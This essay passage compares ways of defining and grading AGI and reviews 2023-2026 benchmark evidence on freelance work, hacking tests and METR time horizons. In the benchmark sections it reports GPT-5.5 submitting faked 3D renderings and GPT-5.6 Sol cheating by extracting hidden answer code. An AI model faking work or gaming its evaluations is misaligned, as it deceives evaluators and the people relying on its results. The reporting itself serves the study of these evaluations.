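If the first AGI arrived by a jump, it could be weaker than later ones and still be far above the AGI threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100 and the last system before it is at 92. If a missing ingredient makes the next system five times as capable, the first AGI is at 460. Low entry is then false, and nobody has ever worked with a system at 110 or 150. The first AGI would still be weaker than its successor if that system reached 600.

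If AI takes over the research instead, and development stays continuous in DeepMind's sense, systems at 105, 130 and 170 exist, each for perhaps a few days. The developer could stop at any of them by limiting computing power or research effort, because those inputs determine the size of each step. If the jump comes from a missing ingredient, no systems exist between 92 and 460, so the developer can't stop partway.

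## 2023 to 2026: from one threshold to a scale of levels

In the arguments up to 2021, AGI was a future technology, clearly different from existing programs. Large language models made that difference less clear. They could translate, write software and discuss almost any subject, so they were general in a way that chess programs were not. But they did much of this worse than a competent person.

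In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft studied OpenAI's GPT-4. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) credits them with showing that GPT-4 could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. In their judgment, it was fair to call GPT-4 an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI (quoted in *Four Phases of AGI*, 2024).

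That phrase hardly makes sense with a single threshold. Either GPT-4 was above the threshold, which was then low enough to include a system with shaky mathematics, or it was below, in the same category as a spam filter. A scale with several levels can give such a system its own level.

### Performance and generality

Later in 2023 a group at Google DeepMind that included Shane Legg proposed a scale. Their paper, *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), rates systems on two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it does that well. A narrow system has a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

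| Level | Cut-off | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, which passes tasks to people |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
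| 4, Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

A general system earns a level by meeting that level's cut-off on most cognitive tasks, though it may do far better on some of them. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they called the chatbots "Emerging AGI". Their table also lists language models as Competent narrow AI, for the few tasks the models did well. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports only this second placement and misreads it as meaning that the chatbots were not AGI at any level.

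Older definitions of AGI correspond to very different levels on this scale. The researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, which corresponds to Level 1. Morris and colleagues place Legg's own definition at Level 2 and the one in OpenAI's charter at Level 4.

If the threshold is Level 1, the first AGI was weaker than later ones. *Four Phases of AGI* suggests that GPT-3, from 2020, was the first system that was general but below human level, and later models are far better. But most people who ask whether the first AGI will be weaker mean Level 2 or higher.

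Level 2 is more demanding than the word "competent" suggests, because the comparison group for each task is adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English, for example, has to match the median of people who are literate and fluent in English. Most people have never learned accounting, organic chemistry or Portuguese, and probably nobody reaches the skilled median on most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues, again including Legg, equate Competent AGI with a system "roughly as intelligent as a single human". By the original definition, though, even a system that only just reached Level 2 would have broader skills than any single human.

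The scale also links levels to risks, and some risks fall as others rise. Morris and colleagues expect Expert AGI to bring mass job losses but to make fewer plain mistakes than weaker systems. They associate the most extreme dangers, such as an AI that deceives its operators, with the top two levels.

### Why autonomy has its own scale

Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of both axes because designers and users choose how much freedom to give a system. Their separate autonomy scale runs from no AI through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to AI as an agent. More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy practical, but people can still choose lower ones, as when a teacher may want pupils to write an essay without AI.

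"Levels of AGI" predicted in 2023 that fully autonomous AI agents would probably require Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. People have since given much less general systems a great deal of autonomy. For example, Genewein and colleagues mention AI that autonomously found and confirmed nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them.

This doesn't quite refute the forecast. Morris and colleagues had pointed out that an uneven system might handle more autonomy in its strong areas. Their top autonomy level also requires good judgment. An agent must follow human wishes without constant oversight and know when to consult someone, so running unattended isn't enough. Autonomy is also a poor sign of whether a system has passed the AGI threshold, since a company can let a pre-AGI system run all night and use a post-AGI system to check spelling.

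### What the levels leave open

The largest gap in the scale is the share of tasks a system has to pass. Morris and colleagues define each level by performance on "most" tasks, which could mean 51%. Elsewhere they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, and they decline to set a figure. A system could meet the lower standard years before the higher one. Morris and colleagues also leave the list of tasks open, and they describe the properties a good test should have without proposing one.

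*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several ways of defining AGI, finds that the scale needs to specify more fully how percentiles map to levels. It credits the scale with making it harder to move the goalposts, but notes that there is no fixed procedure for revising it, and that choosing the tests and certifying the results remain tied to the institution that wrote it. This last concern is reasonable, because Google DeepMind builds some of the systems that the scale would grade.

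According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected that the generality axis treats generality as either present or absent, and proposed five degrees of it based on how many tasks an agent has mastered. This seems like an improvement, because a model that handles text well but fails with images and long projects is hard to describe as simply narrow or general.

Percentiles also show how people rank but not how far apart their abilities are. Suppose ability at some task follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, as IQ scores do. The 90th percentile is then about 119, the 99th is about 135, and the best of eight billion people scores about 195. A system whose score rises 40% a year would go from Competent to Expert in about six months and from Expert to Exceptional in less than five, but would need another thirteen months to beat everyone.

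If such systems came out only once a year, one would score 99 and the next 139. Releases would go straight from Emerging to Exceptional, with no Competent or Expert system in between. So someone can accept that AGI comes in levels without accepting that it will arrive gradually.

### Phases, roles and hours

*Four Phases of AGI* sets different boundaries, dividing AGI into below-human, human-level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent phases. Human-level AGI can do a wide range of the valuable tasks that people normally do, though not necessarily all of them. The moderately superhuman phase begins when people regularly see AI do things that no human they know of could have done. AI becomes superintelligent when it would reliably win a struggle against humanity.

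That last boundary is about power, which depends on more than skill. An AI could be better than people at nearly every cognitive task and still lose to them if they controlled its electricity supply. Such an AI would be a superintelligence by the usual definition, but not by this one.

The essay describes the phases as bands with blurred edges and very different widths. It compares the human-level band to visible light, which is a sliver of the electromagnetic spectrum. In this picture, a fast takeoff means that the moderately superhuman band is narrow. The essay gives one possible scenario, with human-level AGI from 2025 to 2028, moderately superhuman AGI until 2035 and superintelligence after that.

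The author expects a wide gap between beating one person and beating everyone, since large companies and governments already employ up to tens of millions of people. Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that computers would match one human brain in 2023 and all human brains in 2050. This implies that computing power grows about 2.3-fold a year. At the tenfold annual growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same gap would close in ten years. (Having as much computing power as humanity is not the same as being able to defeat it, so this is at most a rough guide to the width of the band.)

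OpenAI's scale ranks systems by the kind of role they can fill. According to Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, the company showed its employees five levels in July 2024:

1. chatbots
2. human-level problem solving
3. agents that can take actions
4. AI that can aid in invention
5. AI that can do the work of an entire organisation

Executives reportedly told staff that OpenAI was at Level 1 and close to Level 2, which they described as solving basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate but no tools. Goldman points out that the list doesn't include the term AGI. AGI could be Level 4, Level 5 or something beyond, which leaves OpenAI free to decide later. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) adds that these levels measure the complexity of the tasks AI can perform, so even a Level 5 system might be a tool, without a lasting identity or social agency.

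In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed comparing AI systems with human experts who have a set amount of time. A system is a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time t to do the task. A one-minute AGI beats experts at tasks they can do in a minute, such as answering a question about a short passage. A one-month AGI beats them at projects that take a month.

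This idea replaces the single threshold with a scale, and it makes forecasts easier to check, because a person who expects AGI in 2030 has to specify the length of task it will handle. Ngo also extended the idea to groups of experts. Genewein and colleagues' minimum for superintelligence fits this version, since it requires beating tens of thousands of experts who have ten years.

The scale works well only if longer tasks are harder, which is generally true for people. A person who can run a month-long research project can also describe what is in a photograph. AI systems don't reliably follow this pattern.

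### One system on four scales

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released by September 2026, gets a different kind of grade on each scale. Some of the evidence is about other leading models, so the placements below assume that Astra is roughly typical of them.

| Scale | Placement | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Level 1 of 5, Emerging | Not yet general enough |
| Four Phases | Phase 2 of 4, human-level | A wide range of valuable work |
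| OpenAI's levels | Level 4 of 5, invention | New mathematics |
| t-AGI | No single value | Long software projects, but failures on basic tasks |

The first placement follows from Genewein and colleagues' view that current models are not yet general enough for Competent AGI. That leaves them at Level 1, where ChatGPT was in 2023. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's new institute for debate about AGI likewise said that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

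A grade that hasn't changed since 2023 seems too harsh. Since then, AI has proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can blow up in finite time, and has produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. Level 1 covers such a wide range of ability that these results don't change the grade. If "most tasks" means just over half, Astra may well have reached Level 2 already.

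The mathematical results count for much more on OpenAI's scale, where aiding in invention is enough for Level 4. No comparable results show that AI can do all the work of an organisation. On the Four Phases, the mathematical results look like early signs of the moderately superhuman phase, but the label would fit only if AI produced such results consistently and in many fields.

For t-AGI, the value of t depends on the task. Genewein and colleagues cite the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, which would take one expert far longer. For software work of this kind, t might be months. For the basic tasks that models still get wrong, t could be less than a minute. Ngo's definition requires success on only most tasks, so a single figure must exist in principle, but it would hide how much t varies between tasks, which is the most important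 fact about the system.

The scales differ mainly in how they treat uneven ability. OpenAI's levels rate a system by the best thing it can do, while Levels of AGI rates it by the level it reaches on almost all tasks. Because Astra's abilities are uneven, it ranks near the top of OpenAI's scale but near the bottom of the one in Levels of AGI.

### OpenAI and the continuum

In February 2023, OpenAI placed the first AGI on a continuum, but thought that even a transition that began slowly would probably happen "pretty quickly in the final stages". At the time, it defined AGI as AI "generally smarter than humans" and thought that such a system might speed up its own development.

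In December 2024, at a *New York Times* conference, Sam Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people expected and matter much less, and that a "long continuation" would then lead from AGI to superintelligence. He was in effect predicting that the first AGI would meet a low threshold and that later systems would keep improving. His guess that AGI would matter less than expected is easier to defend if the threshold is low. An AGI that only just matched people might well change little at first, but it is hard to see how one that outperformed them at most economically valuable work could matter less than expected.

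OpenAI said in 2025 that it had once expected a discontinuous moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It said this view led it to treat each system with more caution than the system's abilities seemed to call for. Its example is GPT-2, a 2019 language model that it at first held back for fear of misuse. OpenAI therefore probably changed its mind between 2019 and early 2023. It now uses the view that progress is continuous to justify releasing systems step by step, so it has a practical stake in that view being right.

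"Continuum" also has an exact meaning in theory. Legg and Marcus Hutter defined a measure of intelligence, which Genewein and colleagues use to ground their discussion, as performance across every task that a computer could pose:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, μ is a task, and V is the system's expected reward on that task. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. A task whose description is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can fully run, gets the highest possible score.

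The formula doesn't mark a human level. Genewein and colleagues conclude that they don't need a precise threshold for AGI, as long as superintelligence is far above it. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) opens with the same idea of a continuum. But the formula can't grade Astra, because no program can calculate K for every task. Genewein and colleagues also warn that the abilities of real systems may be jagged, even though the theoretical measure rises smoothly with computing power.

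### Two dates for AGI at Google DeepMind

Legg divided the continuum into three stages in a December 2025 podcast episode, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Superintelligence comes after that. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expected minimal AGI in about two years and full AGI three to six years later.

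In his test for minimal AGI, a system first has to pass a broad set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system then spend months looking for a weak point, and they must not find one. This applies the weakest-skill rule strictly, so the test would be very hard for jagged systems to pass.

In September 2026 Legg told the *Financial Times* that he still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and he rejected claims that Astra was already AGI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported the interview in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面*.

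Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, uses "AGI" only for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October 2026 he expected such a system within two to three years, around 2028 or 2029 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Earlier that year his estimate had been three to five years.

Hassabis proposes an "Einstein Test" of whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Almost no human could pass, so the standard is the best work humans have done rather than what a typical person can do. A system that passed might still fail at something any adult can do, so a pass wouldn't establish the full range of abilities. A failure might only mean that the books and papers available in 1911 contain too little text to train a good model.

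The two forecasts look close together, since one man gives AGI an even chance by 2028 and the other expects it around 2028 or 2029. But Hassabis's AGI is much nearer to Legg's full AGI. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028 and Legg's gap of three to six years still holds, full AGI comes between 2031 and 2034. On the stricter definition, then, Hassabis is the more optimistic of the two by roughly two to six years. (Legg may have shortened the gap since December 2025.)

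*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that much of the apparent disagreement about AGI dates comes from different definitions. Here, though, the different definitions make a real disagreement look small.

Legg uses "AGI" in more than one way. His forecasts are about minimal AGI, but the essay he wrote with Hassabis and Google's James Manyika to launch the DeepMind Institute in September 2026 defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Suppose one system passes Legg's test for minimal AGI in December 2027 and another meets Hassabis's definition in 2029. Throughout 2028, Google DeepMind could accurately call the world post-AGI by the first standard and pre-AGI by the second. The first minimal AGI would also be weaker than the first full AGI, unless a single system met both standards at once.

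## 2023 to 2026: whether later models are always more capable

Companies have released hundreds of language models since GPT-4, and that record can test whether later models are necessarily more capable. If new pre-AGI models are sometimes worse than older ones, there is little reason to expect AGI systems to be different. But a weak new release doesn't reduce the capability of the best model available.

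### Freelance projects and simulated networks

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 real freelance projects to test whether AI agents can do paid remote work from start to finish. Most came from experienced freelancers on Upwork, who sold the researchers work they had already done. Each project consists of a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture and game development. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

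An agent gets the brief and the files. Trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The share of projects that pass is the agent's automation rate. The index leaves out projects that require dealing with other people, so in that respect it is easier than real freelancing.

| Reported | Best agent | Automation rate |
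|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The two middle figures appear in 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July update. Anthropic gave the last figure in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The record rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, though the best agent still fell short of the professional on most projects.

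Better models explain only part of this. In July the testers also added a second agent that inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for changes. They let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. US export controls ended its test after 218 projects, but its success rate would still have been 14.6% if it had failed all 22 remaining projects.

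The testers needed human evaluators because an automated judge calibrated on older models overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold, 新智元 reports. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked renderings, which evaluators could detect only by opening the 3D model.

Anthropic's November results put GPT-6 Astra, which was already out by September, at about 21%. So among the systems with published scores, the first to pass a 20% threshold would have scored barely above it, while the first to pass a 25% threshold would have scored 41.3%. When scores rise in steps this large, whether the first system to qualify scores just above the threshold depends partly on where the threshold is set.

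Hacking tests show an even sharper improvement. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs models against simulated company networks. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete a 32-step network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute later introduced its hardest network, Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June, never beat it, but GPT-6 Astra beat it in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The tests had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

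A single network that a model either beats or doesn't is an all-or-nothing test, so going from never to always in one generation can exaggerate the gain in ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on many separate challenges. The success rate rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category. On the smaller network, the gap between models is also less dramatic when measured by steps completed than by whether they finished. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

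### How long a task the best model can finish

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks first, and the time they take becomes the task's length. METR then fits a curve to each model's results. It can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the model's "50% time horizon". If β is 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon completes 80% of ten-hour tasks.

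A model's time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take a person. The AI usually finishes them several times faster. The model's success rate is about half across tasks of that length, but it can be much higher or lower on a particular task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

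*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest measurements, which use a new suite with much longer tasks than the old one. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that frontier models can manage doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year.

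Time horizons grew faster than a well-informed forecaster expected. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January she guessed the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months before it.

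The trend is much more certain than the estimate for any single model. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its lower end is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

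How cheating is scored can change which of two models appears more capable, as it does with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. According to eWeek's report on the evaluation (2026), Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The first figure puts Sol slightly behind Opus 4.6, which is several months older, while the second is more than twenty times Opus 4.6's horizon. METR doesn't regard either number as a reliable measurement.

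Equal multiples in time horizon can also reflect unequal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On the freelance projects, length doesn't reliably predict difficulty for AI.

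Most of METR's tasks are also unusually tidy. They involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can mark the answers. The newer suite includes some tasks that need judgment, and Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", but some newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar". The best models are therefore improving on these tasks too, though from a lower starting point.

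Researchers at Epoch AI gave models tasks from their own jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that their successors did not meet the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

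*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The benchmarks and the staff data cover different kinds of work, so a gap is no surprise, but one this large is a good reason not to read a "working week" as a week of anybody's actual job. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew between June and October, though far more slowly than the forecasts, so the gap doesn't show that newer models are no better.

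Progress may well be fastest where it is easiest to measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds an acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the results. Later frontier models are better in every field described here, but by very different amounts.

### An unchanged model can improve

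People keep finding ways to get better results from a model after its developer has finished training it. This makes it harder to compare an old model with a new one, because neither has a fixed level of ability.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed these methods and sorted them into five types:

- tool use, such as letting a model browse the web
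- prompting, such as asking it to reason step by step
- scaffolding, which means software that breaks up a job and calls the model many times
- solution selection, which generates several answers and picks the best
- data generation, which uses a model to produce examples for further training

Some of these involve a little extra training, but it typically costs less than 1% of the original run.

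To compare such different methods, the survey expresses the benefit of each as a compute-equivalent gain. If a tool raises a model's score from 50 to 60, and a developer would otherwise have needed five times the training compute for the same improvement, the tool's gain is 5. Most of the methods had gains above 5, and some above 20. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as in the estimate Shah and colleagues use, a gain of 5 equals about 14 months of that growth and a gain of 20 about 26 months. The gains don't simply multiply, since different methods help with different tasks.

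Solution selection can raise the success rate without changing the model. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, its attempts are independent and someone can recognise a correct answer, ten attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The gain depends on recognising correct answers reliably. A proof-checking program can do this for a mathematical proof, but the automated judge in the freelance test would have accepted a lot of bad work.

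The Center for AI Safety, which built the index with the company Scale AI, also reports newer evidence from that test. It says the critic agent turned extra spending into better work. An AI critic can apparently help improve a piece of work even when it is poor at judging whether the result is good enough.

Longer reasoning has a similar effect. Anthropic's 41.3% is for Fable 5.2 "at high effort", a setting that lets the model work longer. AISI plots a model's progress through a network against the amount of text it has processed, up to 100 million tokens (word fragments), so each model's result is a curve rather than a single score.

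A model can change while keeping the same name. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network in six of ten attempts, compared with three in ten for the earlier version. With so few attempts, two identical systems would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed an industrial network that no earlier model had, which makes a real improvement more likely.

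The first system to cross the AGI threshold will probably get stronger even if nobody trains a successor. Anyone who says the first AGI is weaker than a later system therefore has to specify which version of the first AGI they mean, which tools it has and how much time it gets to think. Otherwise, part of the difference may come from people having spent a year learning how to use such systems, which would have helped the first AGI too.

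People also get more done with newer models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. It was a pilot with a single task, but studies that randomly assign people to different models are rare.

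### When the newer model is worse

Companies sometimes release a weaker model on purpose. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026 and had added Muse Ember by 9 November. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Wonder 44 points on its Intelligence Index and Ember 36, but Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task (*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...*, 2026). Ember is probably the better product for sorting a million customer emails.

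In other cases, a later model is weaker because its developer is behind its competitors. According to *tdko's shortform*, METR measured a horizon of 39 minutes for the June 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against about 90 for OpenAI's o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4, which were both already available. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are regularly behind as well. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, they were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier, so even the best open model at a given time was weaker than closed models released several months earlier.

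In neither case did a developer try to build a better model and end up with a worse one. OpenAI's o3 comes closer to that. It followed o1 and was better at mathematics and programming, but it hallucinated more, meaning that it more often presented false statements as fact. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 33% for o3, 16% for o1 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini on PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people.

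The same document shows that o3 also answered more questions correctly, 59% against 47%. According to OpenAI, o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more true ones and more false ones. If the rates of correct and false answers are both shares of all the questions, o1 gave no definite answer to 37% of them and o3 to only 8%. Which model is better then depends on how much a mistake matters. With one point for a correct answer and a penalty of k points for a false one, o3 scores 59 − 33k and o1 scores 47 − 16k, so o3 scores higher only if k is below about 0.7. That makes o3 better for trivia, where mistakes matter less, but worse than o1 for a journalist checking facts about a living person.

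### Drift and faults

A model can also seem to get worse after release. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while the older, weaker GPT-3.5 got much better at the task over the same months. The researchers attributed GPT-4's decline partly to its being less likely to reason step by step when asked, and found that it had become worse at following instructions in general.

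Many users took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the study had measured changes in behaviour, not a loss of capability. Capability is what a model can do when prompted well, while behaviour is what it does with a particular prompt, which a little further training can change a lot. For example, the study's coding test counted an answer only if it would run exactly as given. The June version tended to add formatting marks around its code, so correct programs failed.

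They also objected that the first version of the study had asked only about prime numbers, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". The figures of 84% and 51% come from a revised version that included composite numbers. These figures weaken the objection somewhat, since 84% is well above chance. But the June result of 51% is about chance, which still fits the idea that GPT-4 had stopped working through the calculation rather than lost the ability to do it.

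The reply is right about capability, but it would not have helped a developer whose program broke overnight much, and the same would be true with an AGI. If an update makes a system stop doing something it could do before, the record x(t) doesn't change, but the system is less useful to everyone who relies on it until somebody finds the right prompt or restores the old version.

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude had deteriorated. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run its models. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected under 1% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic said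 that it never lowers quality because of high demand.

In this case the trained network was the same as in July, and the faults were in the systems that ran it. The three faults took weeks to find, partly because they produced different symptoms on different hardware, so some users had serious trouble while others noticed nothing. The best available system can also get worse when a government orders a model off the market.

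### What it costs to run the first one

A system can be as skilled as its successors and still be weaker if nobody can afford to run many copies of it. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this point in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Developers used to improve models mainly by spending more on training. Training is a one-off cost, and the data centre that trained a model could then run many copies of it. Under that approach, the first AGI would be a large workforce from the start.

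More recent gains have come partly from inference (running a finished model), especially from letting the model reason for longer. Every task requires that extra computation again. Ord argues that if developers reach human level this way, the first human-level systems may be few and expensive to run, perhaps more expensive than the people they match.

In a hypothetical example, a data centre can run 100,000 copies of a model at human speed for $2 an hour each. If the model reaches human level only when it does a thousand times as much reasoning, the same data centre can run 100 copies at $2,000 an hour each. Those copies would count as AGI by any test of skill, but few employers would pay that much for one. If costs then fall tenfold a year, after two years an equally skilled system costs $20 an hour and the data centre can run 10,000 copies.

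Today's best models are expensive but cost far less than $2,000 an hour. Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on the Artificial Analysis index (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*), or about $35 an hour, roughly what a skilled employee might earn. It also took more than four minutes to begin its answer, which is too slow for conversation or anything urgent.

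Failed attempts also cost money. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 allowance on every freelance project, each success would have cost 150/0.161, or about $930, against an average of $633 for the human professionals. (It probably spent less, but checking the work would add to the cost.) With the same allowance and Fable 5.2's success rate, each success would cost about $360. So Ord's worry may have applied to this kind of work in July 2026 and no longer applied by November. That suggests the costly phase could be short, although the first AGI would have to do much harder jobs and might need far more reasoning for each.

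Fifty runs of Muse Ember, the weaker model, cost about as much as one run of Muse Wonder, and may well achieve more on work that splits into many small pieces. Similarly, after AGI arrives, a cheap later model that is slightly less capable than the first AGI could have a much bigger effect on the world than the first one did.

### Which claim survives

Exceptions such as o3 show that later models are not always better at every skill. If AGI requires human-level ability in every skill, the successor to an AGI system could fail to qualify as AGI because of a decline like o3's.

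The evidence from 2023 to 2026 only partly supports the view that the first AGI will barely cross the threshold. On tests that award partial credit, the best scores usually rise in moderate steps, but the best score on freelance work nearly quadrupled from one record to the next. If the first AGI came from a jump like that, it could be well above the threshold.

The rising-frontier claim still holds. In freelance work, hacking, software and even judgment, the best systems of late 2026 outperform the best of a year earlier, and none of the exceptions lowered the frontier. But this pattern covers only a few years, during which developers kept increasing their spending on chips and research, and AI did a growing share of that research. It makes a stronger successor to the first AGI very likely, but not certain.

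## 2024 to 2026: what economists mean by a post-AGI economy

Economists who write about a post-AGI world usually mean an economy in which AI can do all or nearly all of the work that people do, and there is enough computing power for this to affect what people earn. Two economic models of this change define AGI more broadly than usual, to include physical work. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) define AGI as AI that can perform every task people can. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) says AGI exists once computing power can replace people in all economically valuable work, with computers controlling machinery where the work is physical.

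No test of a single AI system can show that a post-AGI economy has arrived, because its arrival also depends on how many copies of the system people can afford to run and what they use them for.

### Wages on the way to AGI

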